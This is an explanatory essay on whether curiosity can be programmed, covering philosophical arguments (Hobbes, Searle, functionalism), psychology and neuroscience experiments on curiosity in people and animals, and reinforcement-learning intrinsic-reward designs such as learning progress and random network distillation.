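# Can curiosity be programmed? The argument from the brain as a computer, and the objections to it

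## What is the argument that curiosity can be programmed?

Curiosity is the desire to find something out, whether or not the answer is useful. Psychologists study it in children and animals, and since about 1990 some AI researchers have tried to build a version of it into machines, called artificial curiosity. Whether they can succeed is partly an engineering question, but it is also a question about minds, because two people can agree on everything a program does and still disagree about whether it wants to know anything.

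Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, argues that curiosity reduces to a simple principle that can be programmed as an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he defined curiosity as the desire to create or find data with a pattern that the observer has not yet learned and that, once learned, lets the observer store the data in a shorter form. He holds that the same drive motivates infants, mathematicians and some artificial systems.

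In January 2010, *Can Curiosity Be Programmed?* (destinyland, 2010) briefly summarized his claim on Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers. Many of the readers who replied made jokes. One offered a tiny script for pestering a father with six questions, one for each question word from "who" to "how". Another reader wrote that of course someone can program curiosity, since people are "big, fleshy, biological machines of sorts". This reader accepted that people do not work as computers do, but argued that the underlying processes are structured and computational, because a chaotic brain would not work. The reader also dismissed in advance any objection based on the soul, as well as the "silly objections" of John Searle, an American philosopher who held that running a program is never enough to give a machine a mind.

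### Hobbes and the mechanical man

The idea is much older than computers. Hobbes seems to have anticipated the Slashdot comment's argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He begins the book by asking why we shouldn't say that automata, which move by springs and wheels like a watch, have an artificial life. He suggests that the heart is a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. A few chapters later he calls reason "nothing but reckoning". He says a logician adds two names to make an affirmation, and two affirmations to make a syllogism, much as a clerk adds up a bill.

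Hobbes's view of curiosity complicates the likeness. He defines it as "desire to know why, and how" and thinks only humans have it, because in other animals hunger and the other pleasures of sense crowd out any care for causes. Paganini (2018), in *Hobbes Philosopher of Curiosity*, ranks him as the most important theorist of curiosity in early modern philosophy. Although Hobbes considers curiosity unique to humans, he still includes it in his mechanical account of the passions. Tabb (2014), in *The Fate of Nebuchadnezzar*, argues that he treats it as an appetite of the same kind as those people share with beasts, and "no less mechanical". For Hobbes, an appetite is a small beginning of motion inside the body, directed towards some object. Tabb acknowledges that Hobbes never explains how these motions arise and takes them as basic.

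So Hobbes's account of curiosity is mechanical but hardly computational. He explains reasoning as reckoning, but he puts curiosity among the passions. On Tabb's reading, curiosity comes before language, and therefore before the reasoning with general names that language makes possible. For Hobbes, people reckon because they are curious. The Slashdot reader went further and treated the wish to know as itself a product of computation, and the modern argument depends on that step.

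### The argument from the brain

Written out in full, the reader's argument has four premises. "The argument from the brain" is a convenient name for it.

1. People are physical machines.
2. The brain processes behind curiosity are computational.
3. Such processes can run on another computer.
4. Whatever runs them is curious.

Conclusion: a computer that ran the right program would be curious.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, though strictly the last three are enough. The first, that people are physical machines, is included because the computational account would be incomplete if something non-physical contributed to curiosity.

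Dualists deny that claim, holding that the mind, or some part or property of it, is not physical. A reader who was a dualist, or close to one, replied to the Slashdot comment the same night. The reader wrote that people have to build their souls by effort, and that the soul is the part of a person that can notice the automatic routines of brain and body and interrupt them. This is an odd objection, since the reader concedes that most of what people do is automatic and exempts only the act of interrupting.

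The best-known opponent of the second premise, that brain processes are computational, is the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. According to Almond's summary in *John Searle* (2009), an interview with the philosopher, Penrose holds that brains rely on physics that no computation can reproduce, so a computer simulation of a brain would not even behave correctly. The Slashdot comment's only support for the premise is that a chaotic brain would not work, which shows at most that brains are orderly. Digestion is orderly too, but few people would conclude that a stomach works by computing. The case for a computational brain needs evidence about what brains do, beyond the fact that they do it reliably.

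Searle rejects the fourth premise, that whatever runs the processes is curious, and so does anyone who thinks only living or conscious things can be curious. Fewer people reject the third premise, at least among those who accept the second, because of a mathematical result from the 1930s.

### One machine for every program

A program is a finite list of instructions that leaves nothing to judgement. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that follows instructions using only a few simple operations. The machine reads a tape one square at a time, and each square is either blank or holds a symbol. A fixed table of rules determines what the machine writes on the square, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next, based on the symbol it reads and its current state.

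Suppose the tape holds three strokes in a row and the machine starts on the leftmost. It needs only one working state and two rules:

- On a stroke, leave it alone and move one square to the right.
- On a blank, write a stroke and stop.

The machine passes over the three strokes to the first blank, writes a stroke there and stops. The tape now holds four strokes, so the machine has added one to three.

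We can also write those two rules in code on a tape, followed by three strokes. Turing showed how to build a single machine that looks up the coded rules and applies them to the strokes, while its own table never changes. It too ends with four strokes. If we replace the coded rules with "on a stroke, erase it and stop", the same machine leaves two. Such a machine is universal, meaning that with the right code on its tape it can do whatever any other Turing machine can do. An ordinary laptop is universal in this sense, except that its memory is finite.

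This is why the third premise seems so easy to accept. If the brain processes behind curiosity are computations in Turing's sense, then any universal machine with enough memory can run them without special brain-like hardware. That condition matters because people also speak of computing in looser senses, for instance when continuously varying quantities act on one another, and Turing's result does not automatically cover those.

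Memory and speed matter as well. One reader who replied to destinyland noted that a computer with little memory may be unable to simulate one with more, and another that simulating even a tiny structure in computational physics or chemistry takes a lot of processing power. Both points are fair, but they bear on whether the program would be practical to run and leave open whether it exists. Much of the thread was a dispute over Schmidhuber's suggestion that a program could in principle compute the whole universe, but the argument from the brain requires computing only the processes behind one human drive.

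### What would make the machine curious

Suppose a computer runs the same processes as a curious brain. The usual reason for thinking it would be curious too is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. A sundial and a quartz watch, for example, have no parts in common, but both are clocks because both tell the time. Similarly, a functionalist thinks curiosity is whatever state arises when a creature meets something unfamiliar, makes the creature investigate, and fades once the creature has learned about it. If both neurons and silicon can do that job, then both brains and computers can be curious.

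Functionalism supports the fourth premise only if the program does everything that curiosity does, which includes making a creature look, reach and ask. A program on a machine with no sensors and no way to act might reproduce the pattern inside a brain and still have nothing to investigate. A careful functionalist will therefore want the computer to have a body, or at least some source of information that it can explore.

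Even then, the premise could be a strong or a weak claim, depending on what "curious" means. A child and a robot could each be shown a closed box. For a web crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows their links, the closest equivalent is a link to a page it has not yet fetched.

A web crawler that follows a link shows curious behaviour, in that it seeks information, whatever goes on inside it. One Slashdot reader thought that on some definitions a crawler is already "definitely" curious. But a simple crawler works through a list of addresses. It fetches the ten-thousandth copy of a page exactly as it fetched the first, and nothing in it corresponds to losing interest.

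Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, observed that babies and scientists explore without any outside reward, and that they lose interest both in what they can predict and in what stays unpredictable however hard they try. He claimed that robots can be designed to do the same. Such a robot has a program that predicts what it will observe and generates an intrinsic reward whenever its predictions improve. If the robot opens a box, it earns this reward while it is learning to predict what is inside. After a few more openings it has nothing left to learn, so the reward stops and it moves on to something else. This is functional curiosity: an internal state that makes a system seek information for its own sake and that fades once the system has learned it.

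Like the robot, the child opens the box and tires of it. But unless everyone is badly wrong about children, the child also consciously experiences wanting to know what is in there. This experience is felt curiosity, and the description of the robot doesn't settle whether the robot has it.

The fourth premise is hard to deny if "curious" is meant in the functional sense, because a computer that ran all the relevant processes, and had a suitable body, would contain a state that did what curiosity does. The premise is probably the most contested of the four if "curious" means feeling curious. A strict functionalist would say that anything with the function also has the feeling, but Searle told Almond that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being and have no mental life.

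Hobbes noticed a small part of this difficulty. He wrote that the desire to know has its own form of speech, the question, but he warned that such forms are not certain signs of the passions, because people can use them whether or not they have the passion. The script that prints six questions to a father illustrates this. It cannot take in an answer, so what it does is not even curious behaviour.

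### Machines, computers and programs

Searle's objection has a different basis from the appeal to the soul, though the Slashdot reader dismissed the two together. In his interview with Almond, ten months before the Slashdot thread, Searle agreed that people are machines, provided that "machine" means a physical system capable of performing certain functions. He had gone further in 1980, writing that only a machine could think, and only a very special kind, namely brains and machines with the same causal powers. Course notes in the MIT Open Learning Library quote the passage.

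He also agreed that people are computers, in the sense that a person who adds one and one is computing. But he denied that a mind is a program. He argued that a program manipulates symbols by their shape, and that this does not supply the meaning that thoughts have. He supported this argument with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions written in Chinese by following rules, though he doesn't understand the language.

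These are three separate claims. A steam engine is a machine, but nobody thinks a program drives it. Someone doing long division on paper is carrying out a program, but it does not follow that their boredom with the exercise is a program too. Calling a mind a program is a much stronger claim, because it means that the right instructions would produce a mind wherever they ran, on neurons or on silicon. Biology supplies plenty of evidence that people are machines. It takes further argument to show that curiosity is computational, and still more to show that the computation alone is enough. The Slashdot comment goes from the first claim to the last in a couple of sentences. Searle argues that a computer, considered only as something that runs a program, is "not enough of a machine", because computation is an abstract mathematical process and brains work by real transfers of energy.

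### Two routes to the conclusion

A person could doubt all four premises and still set out to program curiosity. Schmidhuber's case, which we can call the direct route, does not have to rely on claims about the brain. He defines curiosity, writes a program to fit the definition and observes what the program does. In *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, he describes the resulting agents as having "an intrinsic desire to explore the world". In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) spelled out the inference that if such a drive explains curiosity, then a machine built with that drive might be curious too, though he had reservations about the principle.

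A more modest example comes from a reply to destinyland. A programmer recalled working on financial software for a bank in the 1980s and being assigned to make it curious. He gave each path that the program was evaluating a weight that moved towards 1 when the program was "curious" about it and towards 0 when that curiosity was "satisfied", without ever quite reaching either. The program adjusted the weights itself and used them to choose its paths, and it produced results that nobody had expected. This is one man's recollection, with no code to check. He called the result a "facsimile" and said that the program acted as if it were curious, but no test of its behaviour could have shown whether it really was. This is a weakness of the direct route, because a program can fully satisfy a definition of curiosity and still lack whatever the definition leaves out.

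The argument from the brain avoids that danger because it needs no definition of curiosity. It works like an existence proof in mathematics. We can be certain that at least two people in a room of 367 share a birthday without knowing who they are. In the same way, if human curiosity exists and the four premises hold, then some program must have it, even if nobody can say which. But the argument doesn't show how to write such a program. The shortest one might be about as long as a complete description of a human brain, and it might be impossible to write except by copying a brain.

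If the premises of the brain route hold for felt curiosity as well as functional curiosity, it shows that everything human curiosity includes can be programmed. The direct route shows this only for what its definition of curiosity covers, but it can succeed even if Penrose is right about physics or people have souls, because a robot can lose interest in a box regardless of how human brains work. The direct route therefore depends heavily on its definition, which can be checked against curiosity in humans and other animals.

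## What is curiosity in people and animals?

Anyone who writes a program to fit a definition of curiosity needs to know what curiosity is like in people and animals. Psychologists broadly agree that people and many other animals will work for information that brings them no food, money or safety. They disagree about what triggers curiosity, and about whether it is a pleasure or something closer to an itch.

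Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who began writing about curiosity in the 1950s, distinguished two kinds. Specific epistemic curiosity is the desire for a particular piece of knowledge, as when someone can't rest until they remember an actor's name. Diversive perceptual curiosity is the desire for new stimulation that comes with boredom, as when someone flicks through television channels. Psychologists find diversive curiosity in various animals but attribute epistemic curiosity mainly to humans, so Hobbes may have been partly right that only people desire to know why.

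### What sets curiosity off

Berlyne thought that novelty, surprise and conflict between ideas raise arousal, the general alertness of body and brain, and that people look for answers partly to lower it. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, call this an aversive motivation, because people seek knowledge to end the discomfort of uncertainty. On this view, greater conflict produces stronger curiosity.

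George Loewenstein, an American behavioural economist, proposed in 1994 that curiosity comes from an information gap, the distance between what people know and what they want to know. Learning a little about a subject makes people want to know more, so the gap widens at first and closes only later. Someone who can name three of the Beatles will want to know the fourth, while someone who has never heard of the band doesn't feel that anything is missing. The theory predicts that curiosity is low in people who know nothing about a question, rises as they learn a bit, and falls again once they are nearly sure of the answer.

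A later view ties curiosity to learning progress, the rate at which a learner's prediction error falls. Prediction error is the gap between what the learner expected and what they observed. The idea has roots in robotics, and Schmidhuber's box-opening robot works on much the same principle. If people work this way, they should prefer whatever they are getting better at. For example, a beginner at the piano would neglect both the scale they have mastered and the sonata they can't begin to play.

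A coin toss shows how this view differs from the others. Nobody can predict a fair coin better than half the time, however many tosses they watch. If uncertainty alone drove curiosity, people would stay fascinated by the coin. If curiosity follows learning progress, they should lose interest because their predictions don't improve.

Desvaux and colleagues treat such accounts as complementary. They say curiosity is also a metacognitive feeling, one that gives people information about the state of their own knowledge. They describe a 2025 framework by Erdemli and colleagues in which curiosity is an emotion that depends on how people judge a gap in their knowledge. If the missing information seems important but they doubt they can cope with it, they become anxious and avoid it, as some people avoid opening a letter from a hospital. The size of the gap alone would not explain this avoidance.

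### Paying for the answer

Loewenstein later helped test his own theory. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues had 19 students at the California Institute of Technology read 40 trivia questions in a brain scanner. The students silently guessed each answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7, and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100%. Then they saw the question again, followed by the answer.

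Curiosity was highest when confidence was around 50%. The team measured uncertainty as P(1 − P), where P is the student's confidence written as a fraction. This is zero when a student is sure that the guess is right, or sure that it is wrong, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is one half. The curve that best fitted the ratings was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P),

with curiosity measured in standard deviations from each student's own average. On this curve, a student who is 46% confident is about half a standard deviation more curious than usual. A student with no confidence at all is about half a standard deviation less curious than usual, and a student who is certain is almost 0.9 less.

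This is the hump that Loewenstein predicted. It also fits Berlyne's account, because a student who thinks a guess is equally likely to be right or wrong is in the greatest conflict about it. The correlation between uncertainty and curiosity was 0.44, so uncertainty accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the curiosity ratings. Much of the rest presumably depended on whether a student cared about the subject.

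When a question made the students more curious, the scans showed more activity in the left caudate. This is part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that becomes active when people expect a reward. The team took this as a sign that curious people anticipate rewarding information. But they acknowledged that the striatum also becomes active when people pay attention or prepare to move, so the scans alone could not confirm this interpretation.

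They therefore made people give up tokens or time to see answers. Ten students received 25 tokens to spend on 50 questions, at one token per answer, so seeing one answer meant giving up another. Twenty others had to wait a random 5 to 25 seconds for each answer. They could skip to the next question at any time, but then they never saw the answer. Students in both groups were more likely to spend a token or wait when they were more curious about the answer, and the pattern was significant in 28 of the 30 students taken individually. Each standard deviation of extra curiosity went with 3.7 more seconds of waiting. That is a short time, but the students got nothing for it except the answer to a trivia question.

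In another experiment, 16 students answered the questions outside the scanner, and 12 of them came back 11 to 16 days later for a memory test. When they had originally got a question wrong, they were more likely to remember the correct answer if they had been curious about it.

### Memory for strangers' faces

In *States of curiosity modulate hippocampus-dependent learning via the dopaminergic circuit*, Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014) tested whether curiosity also helps people remember things they aren't curious about. Nineteen people rated their curiosity about a series of trivia questions, then saw the questions again in a brain scanner. After each question they waited 14 seconds for the answer, during which they saw a photograph of an unrelated face. Afterwards the team gave them a surprise memory test on the faces, and then tested them on the answers.

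Participants recalled 70.6% of the answers they had been very curious about, compared with 54.1% of the others. They were also slightly better at recognizing faces that had appeared while they were curious. They scored 42.4% for these faces and 38.2% for the rest, after subtracting the rate at which they claimed to recognize faces they had never seen.

The benefit for answers is well supported. In a follow-up experiment, it was still present a day later, at 45.9% against 28.1%, and *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* (2022) reports 63% against 40% for questions whose answers the participants had said they didn't know. The evidence for a benefit for faces is much weaker. A day later, the overall scores were 39.6% and 38.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the advantage remained only for faces that people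 recognized confidently.

Later experiments suggest that the benefit for unrelated material varies with the details of the task. *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory* (2021) reports that it depends on how soon the face follows the question. In *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* (2024), curiosity worsened people's memory for unrelated school facts. Perhaps a fact, unlike a face, competes with the question for attention. In *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity* (2025), curiosity did not improve recognition of pairs of photographs, but it slightly improved memory of which photograph's story people had seen, in both young and older adults.

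Findings on the nucleus accumbens, another part of the striatum, are also mixed. Gruber and colleagues found that activity there and in a midbrain area rich in dopamine cells rose with curiosity when the question appeared, but not when the answer did. This suggests that the activity is related more to wanting the answer than to getting it. Kang and colleagues, however, had found no such effect in the accumbens.

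Two later experiments compared curiosity directly with money. In *The effect of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation on memory formation* (2020), the prospect of money raised activity in dopamine-related areas while people read trivia questions, but curiosity raised it in parts of the temporal and parietal cortex instead. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* used magic tricks instead of trivia and found no activity common to curiosity and money in the loop between the midbrain and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. It is still reasonable to think that curiosity draws on the brain's reward system, but it probably doesn't work just like the desire for money.

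### When babies look away

Babies can't rate their curiosity, so researchers can instead measure when they stop looking at something. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a series of animated boxes that repeatedly opened and closed. Each box contained a toy the first time it opened. After that, the probability that the toy appeared ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the box. The box kept opening until the baby looked away for one second or a minute had passed.

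The team calculated how surprising each opening should be using a statistical model of an ideal observer, who starts with no expectation either way and counts what happens. If the toy has appeared four times out of four, the model gives it a probability of 5/6 of appearing again. The surprise of an event, measured in bits, is the negative logarithm to base 2 of its probability, so a fifth toy scores about 0.26 bits and an empty box about 2.6. After two toys and two empty boxes, either outcome scores 1 bit.

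The infants were most likely to look away when an event's surprise score was very low or very high, and least likely when it was about 1.25 bits, the score for an event with a 42% chance. The effect was small and only just statistically significant. It was much larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different object in each.

The model predicts when in a sequence a baby is likely to give up, so the result is more precise than the summary people sometimes give, that babies look longest at moderately surprising things. A baby who abandons a box that always holds the same toy also seems to show the fading that functional curiosity requires. But the experiment doesn't show why moderately surprising events hold babies' attention. Babies might be avoiding events from which they learn little, or, as Berlyne's work suggests, moderate complexity might produce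 a comfortable level of arousal.

### Choosing what to learn

To find out whether people follow learning progress, researchers need a task that stays uncertain however long people practise it. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, included one in an online game with 382 players. The players chose among four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods a particular monster liked. The monsters' tastes followed rules in three of the families, ranging from easy to fairly hard, but were random in the fourth, so nobody could learn to predict them.

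The players tried each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and told the other 186 to play whatever they liked. Choosing blindly would have put 25% of choices in each family. The players preparing for the test made 37% of their choices in the random family, which couldn't be learned, while the others made 23% of theirs there and 33% in the easiest family. Still, 52 of the players with no instruction to learn mastered all three learnable families.

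The evidence that learning progress guided the players' choices comes from models that predicted each choice from how often the player had recently been right about a family, how much that score had lately changed, or both. The model using both did better than either of the others for over 70% of players in each group. Among players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families where they were getting a lot wrong.

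These results only partly support the idea that people choose what they can learn fastest. The average weight that the model gave to progress was close to zero in both groups, but the weights varied widely between players, so progress must have attracted some and put others off. Knowing about progress helps to predict what a particular person will do, but the results don't show that people in general seek it.

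Other experiments found that learning progress attracts people more consistently. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game preferred characters that were newer to them and that offered more progress. Novelty had its own influence in both studies, so learning progress explains at most part of what people choose to explore. Researchers also disagree about how to measure learning progress. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that the formula Poli and colleagues have promoted may lead a learner to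 explore less well than it could.

Being curious about something and deciding to pursue it may also be separate steps. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the effort people expect an answer to take does not affect how curious they are about it. A person might badly want to know how a clock works but not take it apart because that would take all weekend. If the two steps are separate, researchers who measure curiosity only by what people do will sometimes miss it.

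### Monkeys, mice and useless information

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, studied the desire for information that, unlike the answer to a trivia question, had no chance of being useful later. They offered macaque monkeys drinks of water of varying size and let them choose whether to find out the size in advance. The monkeys chose to find out, even though knowing could not change the drink. The dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information about it.

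*To know or not to know?*, a 2024 review, considers whether curiosity explains choices like this. In favour of curiosity, monkeys want the information more when they are more uncertain, and they prefer to have it early rather than late. However, *The value of what's to come* (2020) links the liking for advance information to the value of anticipation. A monkey might enjoy looking forward to a big drink, and a signal that one is coming lets the enjoyment start sooner. In that case the monkey wants good news rather than information for its own sake, so its choice is not functional curiosity.

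This is less of a problem for novelty seeking, since a new object doesn't have to promise a reward. Researchers have traced some novelty seeking to the zona incerta, a thin layer of cells beneath the thalamus. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (Ogasawara et al., 2022), monkeys could bring up an unfamiliar object by looking at a familiar one, and they sought out novel objects less when researchers inactivated the zona incerta. *A cell type–specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (Ahmadlou et al., 2021) found that certain inhibitory neurons in the same region are essential for a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse.

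These experiments are stronger evidence than a brain scan because switching a region off shows that an animal's exploring depends on it, while a scan can show only that the region is active when the animal explores. In the monkeys, many of the dopamine neurons usually associated with seeking rewards did not seem to regulate the search for novelty. Wanting to see something new and wanting to know how much water is coming may therefore rely on partly different circuits, though we could call both curiosity.

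### Twenty programs in the body of a fly

Most of this research starts with an animal and looks for a mechanism. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, a preprint from October 2026, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues started with 20 learning algorithms instead. They trained each one in a simulated fruit fly, using only intrinsic reward and no data from real flies, then compared the results with recordings of nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark.

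From activity in one small region of a real fly's brain, researchers could predict whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later with 66.5% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). From the fly's movements over the same period, they could predict this with 60.5% accuracy. Of the 20 algorithms compared, DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need") matched the flies best overall. Its corresponding accuracies were 82.1% and 74.7%, both higher than for real flies but in almost exactly the same ratio. It also reproduced much of the variety among the flies, some of which tended to turn left and others right. Nine of the algorithms either never turned or turned in only one direction.

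The researchers don't class DIAYN as a curiosity algorithm. They also tested seven algorithms that they do class that way, which reward a program for such things as prediction error or learning progress, and none matched the flies as well overall. DIAYN instead learns a set of distinct habits and rewards the program when its sensory input makes clear which habit it is following. The researchers suggest that each fly may have a fairly fixed way of exploring and that the variety comes from differences between flies, in which case a wandering fly need not be trying to find anything out.

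It isn't a very good test of curiosity, however. The flies were in the dark with their heads fixed in place, so they had little to discover, and a curious animal with nothing to investigate might behave much like an incurious one. The simulated fly could also choose from only seven movements.

### Turning curiosity up and down

Researchers can influence human curiosity by changing a task, without intervening in the brain. *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* (2019) reports that people become more curious about an answer if they first have to predict it. This fits the information-gap account, since a prediction could turn out to be wrong. Desvaux and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by S. Kim and colleagues, in which people were more curious about trivia questions they had answered incorrectly than about those they had answered correctly.

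Curiosity has triggers and depends on circuits that researchers can switch off, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build it. But a circuit can be necessary for curiosity without being all of it, just as a radio needs more than its battery to play music. The monkeys that sought less novelty may have lost the desire for it, or only a step between that desire and the movement of their eyes.

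*Seeking motivation and reward* (2022) defines a reward as anything that prompts and reinforces approach, "without referring to any conscious experience". This definition is sensible for work on mice, but under it information could be a reward for a creature that feels nothing. Kang's students could at least rate how much they wanted to know, but researchers have to infer any felt curiosity in a monkey, a baby or a fly from its behaviour and its brain's likeness to ours.

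## How has curiosity been written as a program, and what did the programs do?

Most curiosity programs use reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually comes to choose the actions that earn more. Usually the reward comes from an outside task, such as the score in a video game. A curiosity program instead generates its own reward, called an intrinsic reward, and its designer must decide what that reward measures. Researchers have changed the measure several times, often because a program could collect the reward without learning anything.

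### Rules for what is interesting

In the 1970s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, which started from simple ideas about sets and searched for new concepts and conjectures. Lenat guided its search with rules of thumb about what mathematicians find interesting, rather than with rewards. One rule favoured extreme cases, and the program arrived at the primes by looking at numbers with unusually few divisors.

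Lenat wrote the rules himself, though, and the program could not write new ones when the old ones stopped finding anything good. The approach that Schmidhuber began in 1990 doesn't need such rules, because it measures interest by what the program can and can't predict.

### From surprise to learning progress

In Schmidhuber's early design, one part of the program predicts what will happen after each action and another part chooses the actions. The second part receives a reward equal to the prediction error, so it favors actions whose results the program predicts worst. As the predictions improve, the error and the reward shrink. In a world without chance, this design is already close to functional curiosity.

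Randomness can trap a program that is rewarded for prediction error. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain that this reward doesn't separate uncertainty that learning can remove from randomness that it can't. Television static stays unpredictable however long the program watches, so the program keeps earning its reward and never leaves. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

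In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the program for a fall in its error. If E(t) is the prediction error at step t, the reward is

r(t) = E(t − 1) − E(t).

This is learning progress, the quantity that Ten and colleagues later looked for in people choosing between families of cartoon monsters.

### Static, a clock and a puzzle

Suppose a program can watch any of three channels. The first shows static, the second shows a clock that the program can already predict, and the third shows a puzzle that it can learn to predict. The table gives invented prediction errors for the program's first four viewings of each channel, and the learning progress since the previous viewing.

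| | 1st viewing | 2nd viewing | 3rd viewing | 4th viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static: error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Static: progress | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock: error | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clock: progress | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle: error | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Puzzle: progress | – | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

If the reward is the error, the program ends up watching the static. After one look at each channel, the program has received a reward of 0.50 from the static, 0.50 from the puzzle and 0.02 from the clock. If it goes back to the puzzle, the error is only 0.35, so it then switches to the static. If it goes back to the static, the error is still 0.50, so it stays there. Over four viewings, the total reward is 2.00 for the static, 1.13 for the puzzle and 0.08 for the clock. The puzzle's total is lower than the static's because the program is learning the puzzle,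 which reduces the error.

If the reward is learning progress, the program has to watch each channel twice before it can compare them. After those two viewings, the puzzle has produced a reward of 0.15 and the other two channels have produced none, so the program keeps watching the puzzle and gets another 0.15, then 0.12.

The error on the puzzle is now 0.08. It can't fall below zero, so the puzzle can yield at most another 0.08 of reward, however long the program watches. If the error is still 0.08 at the next viewing, the reward is zero. None of the three channels then gives any reward, and in a program like this, boredom is just that lack of reward. The program would switch to a fourth channel if someone added one it could learn.

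In practice, errors fluctuate. The error on the static might go from 0.53 to 0.47 and back, and the drop of 0.06 would look like learning. With the formula above, the gains and losses cancel out in the long run. But some designers reward any change in the error, up or down, so that a program will return to things it has begun to forget. Such a program would receive a reward of 0.06 each time the error on the static moved between those two values.

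In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful version of learning progress. It tests the predictor on the same observation before and after the program learns from it, so the program gets no credit just because a later observation happened to be easier than an earlier one.

### Paying for the model

A program with a large memory could still earn a reward by memorizing a stretch of static, because its new predictor would do far better than the old one on that same stretch. Schmidhuber's later measure, compression progress, deals with this by also counting the size of the model. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe the total as the bits needed to write down the model plus the bits needed to write down the data with the model's help. The reward is how much this total shrinks.

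Suppose a program has recorded 1,000 random binary digits, which take about 1,000 bits to store. If it memorizes them, its model grows by as many bits as it saves on the data, so the total stays the same and it earns no reward. If the digits instead alternate between 0 and 1, a 50-bit rule can generate them. When the program finds that rule, the total falls from 1,000 bits to 50, and it earns a one-time reward of 950.

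Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that, with all of these measures, the program can measure how much it has learned only afterwards. A program with thousands of possible puzzles can't work through them all to see which were worthwhile. They therefore ask whether past progress on something predicts future progress. In their mathematical model it does, and the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Calculations with three simple kinds of abstract computer supported this. The result suggests that a sensible policy is to stay with a puzzle a little longer after the error stops falling and then leave it. But they haven't shown that an agent following this policy would explore well.

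### Playing without a score

The prediction-error reward became popular again when researchers combined it with neural networks large enough to play video games from the screen image. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues used it in *Super Mario Bros.* and in VizDoom, a three-dimensional shooting game, sometimes with no reward from the game itself.

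The researchers also tried to stop the program from being distracted by things that had nothing to do with it. They trained a network to work out from two successive screens which action the program had taken in between. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help with that, so the network learned to leave them out of its summary of the screen, and the program had to predict only the summary.

Yuri Burda and colleagues tested curiosity on a much larger scale in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), training agents in 54 environments, including many Atari games, with no outside reward. The agents often scored surprisingly well in the games, though they were never rewarded for their scores.

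Part of the reason is how people design games. A player who does well reaches new places, and a player who dies usually goes back to the start, where a trained program can already predict everything. A program that seeks surprise therefore finds more of it by staying alive. This makes the result weaker evidence about curiosity in general, because the games' designers had already made success lead to new things.

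In the same study, Burda and colleagues put a noisy television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent became much slower to reach its goal. Pathak's summary of the screen can't solve this problem, because the agent's own action causes the change.

Another 2018 paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, by Burda and others, avoided predicting the future. One neural network, with fixed random settings, converts each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers. Its error is larger on unfamiliar screens than on familiar ones, so the error measures how new a screen is. The same screen always produces the same numbers, so the second network never has to predict a chance event.

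The team tried this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. A program that acts at random scores almost nothing, so it has almost nothing to learn from. With the novelty reward added to the game's own score, the agent became the first to beat the average human player without having seen anyone play or having access to the game's internal state. But the reward measures unfamiliarity, not learning, so the agent could be rewarded as much for seeing a new arrangement of wallpaper as for finding a new kind of lock.

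### Measuring the cost of noise

Elmoznino and colleagues show exactly where a reward for surprise goes wrong. On average,

surprise = information gain + noise.

Information gain is how much the program learns from an observation about how its environment works. The noise term is the randomness that would remain even if the program had learned everything about how the environment works. If it has already learned that a coin is fair, each toss produces 1 bit of surprise, and all of it is noise.

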